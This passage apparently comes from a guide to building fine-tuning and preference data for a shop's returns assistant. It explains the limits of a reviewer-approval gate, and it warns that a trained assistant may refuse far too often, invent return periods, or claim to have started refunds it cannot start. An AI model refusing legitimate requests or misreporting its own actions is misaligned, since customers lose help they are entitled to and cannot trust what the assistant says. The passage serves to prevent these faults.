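The fine-tuning file gets one row, with the customer's message and the returns policy in the prompt and the edited answer as the completion. The preference file also gets one row, in the format that Hugging Face's *Data Utilities* uses, with separate fields for the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected answer. That row has to keep A's original wording, because the reviewers compared that text with B. If the shop used the edited answer instead, it would record a preference that nobody expressed.

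### What the gate can't control

The gate checks only the record of reviewers' approvals, so it lets through every defective answer they approved. In the earlier example with one reviewer per draft, about 2.3% of approved answers were defective.

A model can also learn something wrong from answers that are all correct. OpenAI gives the example of a training set in which 60% of the answers are "I cannot answer this", when only 5% of real questions call for that. A model trained on it will probably refuse far too often. The shop could easily make this mistake, because customers tend to write in about doubtful returns. Most of its approved answers may therefore begin with "No", and the assistant may learn to begin that way whatever the question. No check on individual answers would detect this, so someone also has to review the mix of answers in the whole set.

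OpenAI also warns about answers that depend on information missing from the prompt, because a model trained on them may learn to make things up. The reviewers had the returns policy on their screens. If the export leaves it out, the approved "14 days" trains the assistant to give return periods from memory, and it may keep giving 14 days after the shop changes the limit. Including the policy in the prompt gives the model a chance to learn to take the return period from it.

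Answers written by staff carry a related risk. An employee may truthfully write "I have started your refund," and the answer may meet every criterion on the card. But an assistant trained on it would learn to make the same claim even if it had no access to the payment system.

The gate covers only one stage of training. Before fine-tuning, the model was already trained on a lot of web text, probably including other shops' returns policies, and the mask removes none of that. The later preference stage uses the original answer A and can make it more likely relative to B, so the assistant may still shift towards the four-sentence replies excluded from the fine-tuning file. Withdrawing an answer also doesn't undo what a model has already learned from it. To undo that, the shop would have to go back to an earlier version of the model and retrain it without the answer.

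The shop therefore has to test the finished assistant as well as the file. It could ask the assistant about returning opened headphones after 10 days and unopened ones after 20. Both returns are allowed, so an assistant that has only learned to say no would get both wrong.
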